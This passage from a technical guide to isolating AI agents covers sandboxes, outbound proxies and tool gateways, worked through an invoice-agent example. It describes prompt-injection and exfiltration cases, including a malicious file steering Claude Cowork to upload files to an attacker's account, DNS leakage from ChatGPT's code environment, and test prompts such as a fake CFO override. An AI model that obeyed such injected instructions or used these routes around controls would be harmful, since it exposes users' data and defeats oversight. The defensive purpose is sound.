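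Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not rank the products overall. No product met all four of their standards, which covered resistance to escapes, leakage, added protections and patching, and only gVisor fully met the standard for resisting escapes. They did not attempt any attacks or consider the risks of several customers sharing a machine, and the products may have changed since May. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding what to ask a supplier than for deciding which product is safest.

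### Why Anthropic uses three designs

Anthropic has chosen a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. On claude.ai, its chat service, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers with a file system that lasts for one session. The code has no access to the user's computer, so the main risks are to Anthropic's systems and to other customers. These risks favor strong separation between many short sessions. The drawback is that Claude cannot work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

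Claude Code needs the files and tools already on a developer's machine and often runs many short commands in a row. Process limits suit it because they add little delay and leave those tools in place. Anthropic also relies on the user's expertise, since a developer can usually judge whether a command should be allowed to exceed the limits.

Cowork also works on the user's computer, but its office users lack that expertise, so Anthropic relies on the fixed boundary of a virtual machine instead. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the host's password store.

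This isolation also blocks endpoint detection software, which many companies use to look for suspicious programs and files on employees' computers. The software cannot inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that must watch every process as it runs may have to choose weaker isolation or install monitoring inside the virtual machine.

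Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor have all been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. The older components have been attacked and repaired for years. A company building its own system should probably take the isolation from an established project and spend its review time on the code that connects the components.

### Which files the code can read, write and delete

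Many sandboxes restrict writing more tightly than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless administrators block them. That default suits developer tools, which need libraries and settings from all over the machine. The invoice agent doesn't need those files, so its sandbox should start with no access to the host's files.

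Cowork attaches each folder in one of three modes. Read-only mode lets code open files but not change them, and read-write mode lets it create, change and delete them. The third mode allows reading and writing but not deletion. This mode would have stopped the invoice agent from deleting originals it mistook for duplicates, but code that can write to a file may still overwrite everything in it. A company that must not lose a folder's contents needs read-only mode or a backup outside the sandbox.

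Even read-only access can expose secrets. Anthropic lists places in project folders that commonly contain passwords and keys, and suggests copying only the necessary files into the sandbox. An overlay file system can store everything the agent writes in a separate layer, so that people can review the changes before applying them to the original files.

Folder limits can fail when software mishandles symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. If the software checks the path as written and then follows the link, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Anthropic advises resolving links first and checking the path they lead to. The path can also change between the check and its use, which is called a race. To avoid both problems, the software should use the file it checked instead of looking up the path again.

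When code in a container or virtual machine follows a link, it stays in the sandbox's own file tree, which doesn't contain the host's other files. Links are still dangerous when software outside the sandbox opens files the code left behind. If the harness collects a results file that is really a link, it may follow the link with its own, wider access. The harness should therefore accept only ordinary files.

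### Limits on resources and lifetime

A script that tries to use all of a machine's memory can stop everyone else's work without breaking any file access rule. Control groups, a Linux kernel feature, limit the memory, processor time and number of processes available to a group of programs. gVisor relies on the host's control groups for these limits, so administrators who choose gVisor still need to set them.

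Default resource limits may be absent or too high to help. Of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, only gVisor limited the number of processes by default, to 76,946. Anthropic's example of a hardened container allows 100 processes, 2 GB of memory and two processors, and caps two temporary folders at 100 MB and 500 MB. For a container that runs a whole agent, Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* recommends starting with 1 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and one processor, then adjusting for the task.

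None of these settings limits how long a task can run. A script stuck in a loop may use little memory and only one process, yet hold up the queue indefinitely. The harness or another program outside the sandbox has to time the task and stop the whole sandbox if it exceeds its time limit. Stopping only the original script could leave programs it started running.

Destroying the sandbox after each task removes leftover programs, altered libraries and planted files that could affect the next task. Anthropic describes this pattern as creating a new container for each user task and destroying it afterwards. Virtual machines can work the same way if they start quickly enough. A company using this pattern should copy out the sandbox's logs and results first, or it will lose the evidence it needs to investigate a fault.

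Destroying a sandbox removes only the data stored inside it. Anthropic warns that injected instructions can remain in an agent's saved memory, its settings or an attached workspace, and reach the model again when the agent next starts. If the harness keeps one conversation across several tasks, a new container does not erase what the model read during earlier tasks.

Separate tasks may also need separate sandboxes. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated environments, such as virtual machines, with a separate one for each user or workload that must not share data. The same applies to the accounts department, where a malicious invoice from one supplier could lead a script to read another supplier's prices.

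### A sandbox for the invoice agent

gVisor is a reasonable choice for the invoice agent's scripts. They process files from outsiders, so direct access to the host's kernel is an avoidable risk. gVisor also runs on Linux servers without special support for virtual machines. The scripts mostly read a few files and do arithmetic, which avoids its worst slowdowns. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran two common Python data libraries under gVisor as part of their tests, so compatibility is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. But loading such libraries opens many files, and the company should measure the delay before promising quick results.

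A microVM would also work, particularly if the company already has people who run and patch microVMs. The following settings adapt Anthropic's hardened container to the invoice agent. The numbers are starting points for the company to adjust after measuring real batches.

| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor on a Linux server separate from the harness | An escape would require flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel, and would not land on the harness's machine |
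| Programs and libraries | Read-only | A script cannot alter Python for later scripts |
| Invoices | Read-only copies from one supplier | The originals stay out of reach, as do other suppliers' files |
| Working folder | Writable, 500 MB, held in memory | Scripts need space for results, but cannot fill the server's disk |
| User account | No administrator rights and no means of gaining them | A script that misbehaves starts with few powers |
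| Credentials | None | A script cannot leak what it never receives |
| Network | No direct connection; only a link to the outbound proxy | The proxy decides about every outside destination |
| Memory and processor | 2 GB and one processor | One faulty script cannot exhaust the server |
| Processes | 100 | A script cannot multiply without limit |
| Running time | 10 minutes for each script, timed by the harness | A stuck script cannot block the queue |
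| Lifetime | One supplier's batch, then destroyed | Nothing a script changed carries over to the next supplier |

The company could also forbid running program files directly from the working folder, as Anthropic's example does for its temporary folders. This blocks some unwanted programs but not Python scripts, because Python can still read a script from the folder and run it, which the invoice agent needs it to do.

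The working folder is held in memory and shares the 2 GB limit with the scripts, so a full folder leaves about 1.5 GB for calculations. If large scanned invoices need more space, the company can raise the limit or give the sandbox a small disk of its own. Attaching a larger shared folder would also provide the space, but it would remove the separation between suppliers.

Administrators also need to confirm that gVisor applies each setting. Many companies use AppArmor, a Linux feature that adds file and permission rules for particular programs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor silently discards an AppArmor profile supplied in a container's configuration, so an administrator could believe the profile was working. Ordinary containers do apply the profile, so a configuration copied from one of them to gVisor may lose a protection.

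Each supplier's batch should start with a new conversation as well as a new sandbox. Otherwise the model could carry prices from the first supplier into a script for the second. The harness chooses which invoices to copy, and it should copy only the expected file types so that a forgotten password file in the shared folder is not copied too. When a script finishes, the harness should take one named results file of limited size and treat its contents as untrusted data.

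### What the code can still do

A sandboxed agent can still damage anything in a folder it can write to, which for a coding agent may be the whole project. Anthropic advises that after an unattended run, people review the folders they kept writable and, on Linux, anything new that the session created. In Cowork, a compromised agent could damage every file in the workspace the user selected. A backup that the agent cannot write to allows those files to be restored, provided someone notices the damage before the damaged files replace the good copies.

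The invoice agent's writable folder contains only its own temporary work, so deleting that work sets the agent back a few minutes. But the scripts can read every invoice in the current batch, print its contents for the model, and try to send them through the proxy. A malicious invoice can delay its own supplier's batch by making the scripts use up their allotted memory and time. The scripts may also exploit processor flaws that leak data between programs. gVisor's developers say the sandbox provides little defense against these flaws and leave that defense to the host's kernel and the hardware.

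The most likely harm is a wrong answer. A script could misread a decimal point, or follow an instruction in the invoice, and write a total of $4,900 for a bill of $490. The sandbox would not stop this, because the script is allowed to read the invoice and write to the folder where it saves the total.

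## Controlling network traffic with an outbound proxy

The sandbox stops the invoice agent's scripts from changing files outside one folder, but it can't stop them from sending out what they read. Some suppliers bill in euros, so a script sometimes needs an exchange rate from a public website. A script that can fetch a rate from the internet may also be able to send an invoice there. The outbound proxy has to allow requests for exchange rates while blocking any that contain invoice data.

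### One request, step by step

The script uses a standard Python library to request a page from the exchange-rate service. The library reads the proxy's address from the sandbox's environment variables, which are named settings that programs can read. It then contacts the proxy and requests a connection to the service's hostname, the part of a web address that names the server.

The proxy compares the hostname with its allowlist. If the name is listed, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind it and may check that address too. The proxy in Anthropic's Claude Code refuses a hostname that leads only to the user's own machine or to the address where a cloud server can fetch information about itself, often including credentials. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's proxy also blocks names that lead to a company's internal network, unless an administrator allows them,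 and refuses the connection if the lookup fails or times out.

If these checks pass, the proxy connects to the service and relays data in both directions. The script and the service encrypt that data with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so the proxy normally can't read it. The proxy can still record the destination, the time and the amount of data.

If the hostname is not on the allowlist, the response depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code normally asks the user, but in auto mode a classifier model decides. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, its proxy allows the connection unless the allowlist is strict. An invoice agent working through a queue has nobody to ask, so its proxy should refuse every unlisted hostname.

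### Closing every other route

The environment variables only give programs the proxy's address. The sandbox enforces its use by removing every other route. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network, and a relay carries traffic to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly, so Anthropic warns that they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted host.

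A company can apply the same principle to a whole network. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes sending all internet-bound traffic from a company's cloud networks through one central firewall, so an AI agent has the same route out as any other program. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source infrastructure software, published a smaller design that uses the established web server NGINX as the proxy. Firewall rules drop all outbound traffic that does not go through NGINX. In a test of the design, the OpenClaw agent was allowed to reach only two websites. NGINX also logged every request, so administrators could match the agent's outside calls to the user requests that led to them.

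A single route also means that a broken proxy fails closed, because programs have no other way out.

A program can also send data out by looking up a server's address. Lookups normally use the Domain Name System (DNS), which may pass the query to a server run by the owner of the name, so the query itself can carry a small message out even if no connection follows. AWS warns that lookups through its standard DNS service do not pass through the part of the network that its firewall inspects. It offers a separate filter for these lookups, but the firewall has to catch any sent directly to other DNS services, because they bypass that filter.

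*ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers found this gap in ChatGPT's environment for running code. The environment was designed to block direct internet access, but data could still leave through name lookups, which could have exposed users' messages and uploaded files. OpenAI said it had already identified the problem and deployed a fix. The invoice agent's sandbox should have no lookup service. The proxy can look up a name itself after checking it against the allowlist.

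A sandboxed program can also reach outside the sandbox without leaving the machine. A Unix socket is a connection point that lets it use another local program, which may have far more access than the sandbox allows. Anthropic warns that allowing access to Docker's socket, which controls the machine's containers, effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the host. Codex's proxy allows only the Unix sockets on its allowlist, which is empty by default.

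An administrator can also let traffic bypass the proxy by mistake. In Codex, one setting gives commands network access and another turns on the proxy that filters their traffic. Turning on the proxy alone doesn't give commands any network access, but turning on network access alone gives them unrestricted access to the internet. An administrator who adds network access for one task therefore has to confirm that the proxy is on too.

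Web tools need a separate decision because they may not use the sandbox's network. By default, Codex's search tool uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions. OpenAI requires this mode for its own staff. The invoice agent doesn't need to search the web, so the harness can omit web tools from the agent's tool list.

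### How Codex on Windows got an enforced limit

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI replaced its original advisory network limit for Codex on Windows with an enforced one. In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restrictions.

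Windows had no built-in tool suited to sandboxing Codex, a coding agent. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, is for programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may use almost any tool on a developer's machine. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the user's real files and tools, and Windows Home does not include it. The engineers also considered Windows integrity levels, which stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project folder, they would have had to let every low-trust program on the machine write to that folder too.

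They built their own sandbox instead, and at first they wanted it to work without administrator rights. They achieved this for file writes by creating a special identity for the sandbox and giving it permission to write to the project folder. Windows then checked both the user's permissions and the sandbox's before each write, so the limit applied whatever the command did.

Restricting network access was harder because installing Windows Firewall rules generally requires administrator rights. The prototype used environment variables to direct programs to a proxy address where nothing was listening. It also placed dummy versions of some network tools ahead of the real ones. Common tools such as Git then failed, and the user had to approve any operation that needed the internet. But a program could ignore these settings and open its own connection. Wiesen called the protection advisory and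 noted that plenty of well-intentioned software would bypass it because it handled its own networking.

Administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem. The firewall could apply a rule to a user account, a program, or a network address or port, but none of these matched only the sandboxed commands. These commands ran under the user's own account, so blocking the account would have disconnected the user too. Blocking Python would have affected every Python program on the machine, and blocking Codex would have missed the programs it started. The firewall also could not apply a rule to the special identity that controlled file writes.

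OpenAI therefore accepted that setup would need administrator rights. Codex now creates two Windows accounts for its commands, one with network access and one without. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from the offline account, so a program running under it cannot reach the internet even if it ignores the proxy settings.

The separate accounts made the sandbox more complicated. By default, a Windows account can't read another user's personal folder, so Codex has to grant its new accounts read access to common locations. It also has to encrypt the accounts' passwords and store them where the sandboxed commands can't read them. Codex could not reliably start a restricted command under another account, so the engineers added a small program to start these commands and another to handle the setup.

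According to OpenAI's *Windows* documentation, Codex may fall back to the prototype's approach when setup fails, for instance because company policy blocks account creation or firewall changes. Strict management of company laptops can therefore leave Codex with the weaker network limit. Administrators should check which version each machine uses and change any policy that blocks the stronger one.

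Even the stronger version's firewall rules only determine whether a command has network access. The company still needs a proxy to control which destinations the command can reach.

### What decryption adds to a hostname check

TLS hides most of the script's request to the exchange-rate service, including the page requested, any data sent and any account used. A proxy that checks only the hostname can still limit the script to that service with little overhead. AWS notes that its firewall can filter traffic by domain name without decrypting it.

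This check relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Without decryption, the proxy can't confirm that the encrypted request is for the same site. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could therefore reach hosts outside the allowlist. Docker, whose sandboxes for agents use a similar proxy, describes the weakness as inherent to proxying encrypted web traffic. AWS (2025) released a preview of a managed proxy that is meant to protect against false hostnames.

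The IP address for a domain name can also change after the proxy checks it but before the proxy connects. OpenAI describes Codex's address check as "best-effort". Complete protection would require the proxy to connect only to the address it checked. OpenAI recommends that companies expecting hostile name servers also enforce outbound limits at a lower layer, which a network firewall can do.

Some firewalls read hostnames from passing traffic, but this is becoming less reliable because, as AWS notes, modern browsers increasingly encrypt the hostname. A proxy that programs must ask for each connection does not have this problem, because each request includes the destination.

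To decrypt traffic, the proxy answers the script in place of the real site. It presents a certificate (a digital proof of identity) that the company has issued for that site's name. If the sandbox trusts the company's certificates, the script sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy and sends its request. The proxy can then read the request, apply its rules and forward it to the site over a separate encrypted connection.

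| What the company may want to check | Hostname only | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| The destination | The name the program supplies | The name and whether the request inside matches it |
| Reading or changing data | No | Yes, if the service uses the standard types of web request |
| The page or function requested | No | Yes |
| The account used | No | Yes, if the request carries a credential that the proxy can recognize |
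| The data sent | Only the amount | The content, though rules may not recognize everything sensitive |
| The response | Only the amount | The content, which the proxy can filter |

OpenAI's documentation for *codex-network-proxy*, the proxy in Codex, describes a "limited" mode for read-only access. The proxy has to decrypt requests to enforce this mode on encrypted sites, because TLS hides whether a request reads or changes data. Administrators can also write rules that decrypt traffic for particular hosts and check the type of request, the page and other details.

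Decryption also lets a proxy add credentials that the script never receives. In Claude Code, an administrator can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy substitutes the real key in requests to permitted services. Administrators can specify which hosts may receive each key. Without that list, the proxy substitutes the key in requests to any domain on the allowlist, so each key should have its own list. The decryption feature is experimental and is designed to replace credentials, so it does not filter content.

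These checks require extra setup and create a security risk. Every program in the sandbox must trust the company's certificates, and programs look for trusted certificates in different places. Anthropic says Claude Code uses both its own list and the operating system's, but some installations need a recent version of Node.js, the software that runs Claude Code, to read the operating system's list. The company must also protect its signing key, because anyone who stole it could impersonate any website to the machines that trust the company's certificates.

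A decrypting proxy also handles the whole request in readable form, including passwords and suppliers' bank details. The company has to decide what the proxy logs, how long to keep the logs and who may read them. The invoice agent's traffic raises fewer privacy concerns than employees' browsing, but invoices from self-employed suppliers may contain home addresses and personal account numbers.

A proxy that decrypts traffic also breaks some software. A program that accepts only one particular certificate will reject the proxy's. Several common command-line tools written in Go may fail certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. For companies with a decrypting proxy, Anthropic recommends a setting that weakens the sandbox's network isolation.

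Each request to AWS carries a signature calculated from its contents and the sender's secret key, so when Claude Code's proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key, it also has to calculate a new signature. It can do this for ordinary requests but not for streaming uploads, so it blocks any streaming upload signed with a placeholder.

A company can limit these drawbacks by decrypting traffic only to sites where it needs to check more than the hostname. It may need to decrypt traffic even to a site it fully trusts.

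### When data leaves through an approved domain

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so that service's domain was on its allowlist. An outside party reported to Anthropic that this permission could expose a user's files. Hidden instructions in a malicious file led Claude to send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly", even though the data had left. Cowork's proxy had checked that the destination was on the allowlist, but not whose account the request used.

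Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that decrypts traffic to its service. Each Cowork session has its own token, a temporary credential with limited permissions. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries that session's token, so a request that uses an attacker's account fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The check runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and the attacker's credential is valid. But this puts the check closer to the agent's code than a proxy on the host would be, and code that took over the guest kernel might be able to interfere with the check. The company can still revoke a session's token without revoking the user's other access.

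Anthropic concluded that each entry on the allowlist lets Claude use every function available at that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact, but allowing Claude to contact Anthropic's service had also allowed it to upload files to anyone's Anthropic account.

Other shared services carry the same risk. AWS customers all use the same storage service, so a rule that permits the service's domain also permits access to an attacker's storage. AWS lets a company block access to storage outside its organization by adding a policy to its private connection to the service. This policy can stop data from going to the wrong account by checking who owns the storage, while Anthropic's fix can do so by checking which session made the request.

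A wildcard entry allows even more access because it permits every name under a domain. PromptArmor, an AI security company, points out that any customer of a large cloud provider can create a resource under the provider's shared domain. PromptArmor recommends approving the exact hostname of the resource the agent needs instead.

A proxy rule that allows an exact hostname doesn't distinguish between accounts that share it. Docker warns that allowing GitHub also allows any content its users post there and gives agents a possible channel for sending data out. The proxy would also need to check the account or repository. OpenAI similarly notes that a domain rule limits where traffic goes but doesn't establish that the destination is trustworthy.

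### The weakness of custom components

Cowork's proxy failed, but the established isolation software did not. Anthropic takes this as further evidence that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest.

The incident supports only part of that conclusion. The proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. An established proxy with the same list of domains would have let the same files through. Using an established proxy reduces the risk of programming errors, but the company still has to write the rules.

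Recent changes to Claude Code's proxy are better evidence that custom components take time to mature. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to any address that a permitted hostname resolved to, including addresses on the user's machine. Before version 2.1.285, any settings file, including one in a downloaded project, could redirect traffic to another proxy on the same machine. Administrators can now restrict who can redirect traffic this way.

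A company can replace Claude Code's proxy with its own, but it must then do all the filtering itself. Anthropic says that Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic through the replacement. A company that already runs a proxy for its whole network can instead have Claude Code's proxy forward traffic to it. This keeps Claude Code's allowlist but not its check for local addresses, because the company's proxy looks up the domain names.

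For the invoice agent, an established proxy such as NGINX is a better starting point than new software. It still needs maintenance, and CNCF notes that the proxy in its design is one more component the operator must secure and monitor.

### The invoice agent's allowlist

The invoice agent needs two lists of allowed destinations because its scripts run in the sandbox and its harness runs on a separate server. The scripts need exchange rates, while the harness needs the model provider, the tool gateway and a place to store logs. A combined list would let the scripts contact services that only the harness uses.

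The company should specify exact hostnames along with port numbers, which identify particular services on a server. In Claude Code, an entry without a port opens every port on that host. In Codex, an entry that begins with one asterisk covers every name under a domain but not the domain itself, while two asterisks cover both. Because of such differences, a rule copied from one product to another can allow more or less traffic than it did in the first.

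| Entry | Used by | What the hostname alone would grant | How the company narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-rate service | Scripts | Reading any page, using any form and sending data to the operator in a request | Decrypt the traffic and permit only read requests for the rates page, with a valid currency and date |
| Model provider | Harness | Using every function of the provider's service, possibly including file storage, with any customer's account | Permit only the functions the harness uses, and have the proxy add the company's own credential and reject any other |
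| Tool gateway | Harness | Requesting any operation that the gateway offers, including payment drafts | Have the gateway check each operation and its arguments |
| Log storage | Harness | Reading, writing or deleting files in any storage account that accepts the request | Permit only the company's own storage, and only the addition of new log files |

The list has no entry for suppliers' websites. An invoice may link to an online copy, but an attacker who sends a false invoice also chooses where its links lead. If the agent needs the online copy, a clerk can check the link and download the file.

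The scripts also cannot reach public sites that supply software packages. Their sandbox already contains the Python libraries they need, and the company can add others when it builds the next version of the sandbox. An internal package proxy would be one more component to secure, and such a proxy was involved in a 2026 incident discussed under monitoring and patching.

Even the narrow rule for exchange rates lets a little information out, because a script chooses which currency and date to request. The harness can prevent this by downloading a table of rates each morning and copying it into every sandbox, since daily rates are accurate enough for matching invoices. The harness would then need an entry for the rate service, but the scripts would need no network access.

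With an empty allowlist and no other route out, a script can't send an invoice anywhere by itself. It can still print the invoice's text for the harness to pass to the model, and the model can include that text in a call to the finance system.

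## Limiting which business actions the agent can request

The invoice agent has to call the finance system to find orders and draft payments. Without further limits, it could use the same connection to send a request to approve a payment or to copy one supplier's prices into another supplier's record. An outbound proxy that checks only destinations would let all of these requests through, so the tool gateway has to limit which actions the agent can request.

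### One call, step by step

Suppose the agent has matched an invoice to an order and needs to draft a payment of $4,900. The harness proves its identity to the gateway with its own credential, but several clerks may share the agent, so the gateway must also identify the clerk who started the work. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that does this without relying on the harness to name the user. Each user's message is signed with that user's secret key, and every tool call must refer to the latest message the gateway has verified. An invoice may include a claim that the finance manager approved it, but the claim is unsigned and gives the agent no extra rights.

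A signature doesn't help if an instruction in an invoice diverts the agent while it is working for a genuine clerk. The agent's call then has the clerk's authority, and only the rules on that clerk's calls can limit it.

The harness next requests a list of tools, and the gateway returns only those that this agent may use. The MCP standard lets a server vary its list according to the caller's authorization (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The harness puts the list in the prompt, so the model gets no description of the tools that the gateway left out. A full list can be long. GitHub's official MCP server, for example, offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025).

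When the model requests the draft, the gateway checks the tool's name again, because the model could still call a tool that isn't on its short list, using a name it invented or picked up from a document. The gateway then checks the arguments, such as the supplier and the amount. If the call passes, the gateway attaches a credential for the finance system and forwards the call.

If the connection fails before the finance system replies, the gateway can't tell whether the draft exists, and trying again may create a second one. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a gateway that uses signed permissions, addresses this by making each permission valid for only one use. Retrying does not renew a permission, even when the outcome of the first attempt is uncertain.

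Finally, the gateway checks the finance system's reply, removes anything the agent should not receive and logs the outcome. A company also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design for agents that delegate work to one another, in which the gateway blocks any action it cannot log.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers divide the check on each call between two components. The policy decision point receives a description of the proposed call and returns a decision. The policy enforcement point sits in the call's path and forwards or blocks the call according to that decision. The decision may come with conditions. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), for example, the decision point can require changes to the call's arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out.

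A company needs to know whether a product only decides which calls are allowed or also enforces that decision. By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict, and the harness then makes or drops the call, so the gateway can't stop a harness that ignores the verdict. With an optional setting, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself.

If a separate component evaluates the rules, a company can change them without changing the software that handles calls. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* gives a worked example for agents that change cloud systems. The gateway checks that a request has the right form, then sends it to Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for evaluating rules. If the rules allow the change, the gateway puts it in a queue, and a short-lived environment carries it out. This design adds a second component that can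 fail, and the gateway must refuse calls when that component does not respond.

That example has two types of rules. A role-based rule grants permissions according to the caller's job, so one agent may change every environment while another may change only those used for development and testing. An attribute-based rule checks properties of the caller, the request or the circumstances. The example allows a change only if its plan matches a registered copy and the request arrives during working hours.

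The article gives the working hours in UTC, but the sample code checks them against New York time. The gateway enforces the code, so it would reject a change at 10 a.m. UTC even though the written policy allows it.

For the invoice agent, a role-based rule can permit payment drafts, and an attribute-based rule can restrict them to the supplier whose invoices the agent is processing. The gateway must take that supplier's identity from the harness's record of the batch. If it relied on the model's own arguments, a diverted model could draft a payment to any supplier and satisfy the rule by naming that supplier.

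Before applying the policy, the gateway can check a call against the tool's input schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. A schema can require the amount to be a number and reject unexpected fields. The policy should determine whether $5,100 is too much, because that depends on who is calling and why. Kodathala's gateway checks the role first, then the arguments, then the number of recent calls. Refused calls don't count toward the limit on recent calls, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust the agent's allowance.

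A tool that does too much is hard to govern with such rules. Errico and colleagues give the example of a database tool that accepts any query in SQL, the standard language for databases. To limit it, the gateway would have to work out what each query does. They recommend tools for specific purposes, such as one that takes only a month and year and returns the revenue for that month. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent should have a tool that searches for orders rather than general access to the finance database.

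A recent change to MCP makes the first part of the check easier. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. This is enough to enforce a rule about which tools an agent may call. But the payment amount is normally inside the message, so a gateway that reads only headers cannot distinguish a $490 draft from a $49,000 one. The gateway also needs assurance that the header and the message name the same tool, and the standard defines an error for requests in which they differ.

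### Why the finance system must refuse other callers

Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent harnesses without turning off their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools, so the gateway never received a call and none of its rules could have prevented the action.

The company can switch off overlapping tools, and the sandbox can block other routes to the finance system. Both measures work only if someone has found every tool and route. It is more reliable for the finance system itself to reject agent calls that do not come through the gateway.

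*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) presents a design based on this requirement. The person or organization responsible for an agent digitally signs a document called a mandate, which lists the tools the agent may call, the limits on their arguments, how long the mandate is valid and on whose behalf the agent acts. Each permission also states whether a matching call goes ahead automatically or needs a person's confirmation, and a mandate can forbid a call outright. A proxy between the agent and the MCP servers checks every call against the mandate.

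The MCP servers accept connections only from the proxy. They use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present a certificate. A script that knew a server's address could not open a session, because it would lack the private key for the proxy's certificate. The protection therefore depends on keeping that key where no agent can read it.

Racioppi's proxy refuses a call if the mandate has expired, the tool is unknown or the proxy cannot verify the signature. It also refuses calls when its list of withdrawn mandates is out of date, so an administrator who withdraws a mandate knows the longest it could remain in use. The rules can make only simple comparisons, such as whether a number falls within a range. Racioppi chose this restriction so that the proxy could output a one-line explanation of each check. The restriction also helps meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism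 be small enough to analyze.

*Mandato* is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements. The planned tests include measuring how much delay the proxy adds and checking whether the log stays complete when components crash. The requirement that servers accept connections only from the proxy is the least speculative part of the design, because it relies on mutual TLS, which is long established. Racioppi acknowledges that the rules "bound authority, not judgment", so a call can satisfy all of them and still be a mistake.

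Employees in the accounts department also use the finance system, so it cannot accept connections only from the gateway. Instead, the company can give the agent an account that works only from the gateway, and keep employees' logins out of the sandbox. The agent's account should have permission only to read orders and create drafts. The finance system would then reject the agent's approvals even if an administrator mistakenly allowed them in the gateway. *Bounded Agents* likewise treats the gateway as an addition to a business system's own authorization checks.

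### Telling the model or hiding the tool

To avoid this work, a company might list the permitted tools in the prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared that approach with a proxy that hides forbidden tools. The study used 507 tool descriptions modeled on real services, each labeled with a field such as payments or analytics. An agent could use only the tools whose labels its role allowed.

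Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to make an agent use a tool from the wrong field. Some named the forbidden operation, while others implied it, claimed special authority or put a harmless step first. In one task, an analytics agent received a message from a supposed chief financial officer who wanted to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. Uppala measured the unauthorized invocation rate, the share of tasks in which the model selected a tool outside its permitted field.

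Three models each did every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools from both fields and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools with a prompt that named the permitted ones and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy supplied only the permitted tools.

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, permitted ones named in the prompt | Permitted tools only |
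|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The second column measures disobedience, unlike the first, where nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. The same prompt nearly eliminated violations by Llama, but Qwen still chose a forbidden tool in more than a third of the tasks. A company that wrote such a prompt would need to test it on its own model to know which result to expect.

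Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, which probably raised the rates. In a separate test, the models could respond without calling a tool, and 100 of the requests needed a tool outside the agent's permitted field. When the prompt named the permitted tools, Haiku made no call for 99 of them. But it also completed fewer than a fifth of the legitimate requests in that test, so some of the 99 may reflect a general tendency not to call tools.

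The study tried one prompt on three models, two of them small, so a better prompt or a newer model might do better. But when Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios on a larger and more recent group of models, the share of attacks refused still ranged from 38% to 100% among those that completed all eight.

The 0% in the last column is true "by construction", as Uppala puts it. The model chooses from a list that leaves out forbidden tools, so it cannot choose one, whichever model is used and however the task is worded. If the model produced the name of a hidden tool anyway, the proxy's second check would refuse the call. The result is a reason to use the proxy, but it does not measure how well the proxy withstands attack.

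The zero also depends on Uppala's assumptions that the service issuing the agents' identities was trustworthy and that every tool was labeled correctly. If someone labeled a refund tool as analytics, the proxy would offer it to the analytics agent. The measure also doesn't include misuse of permitted tools. When Llama had only permitted tools and a request that none of them could satisfy, it still called a tool 71% of the time.

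Compared with naming the permitted tools in the prompt, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate on legitimate work from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy did not block any permitted call, so the differences came from how the models chose among the tools they could see. A company should therefore test how well its agent does ordinary work with the shortened list before relying on it.

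### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

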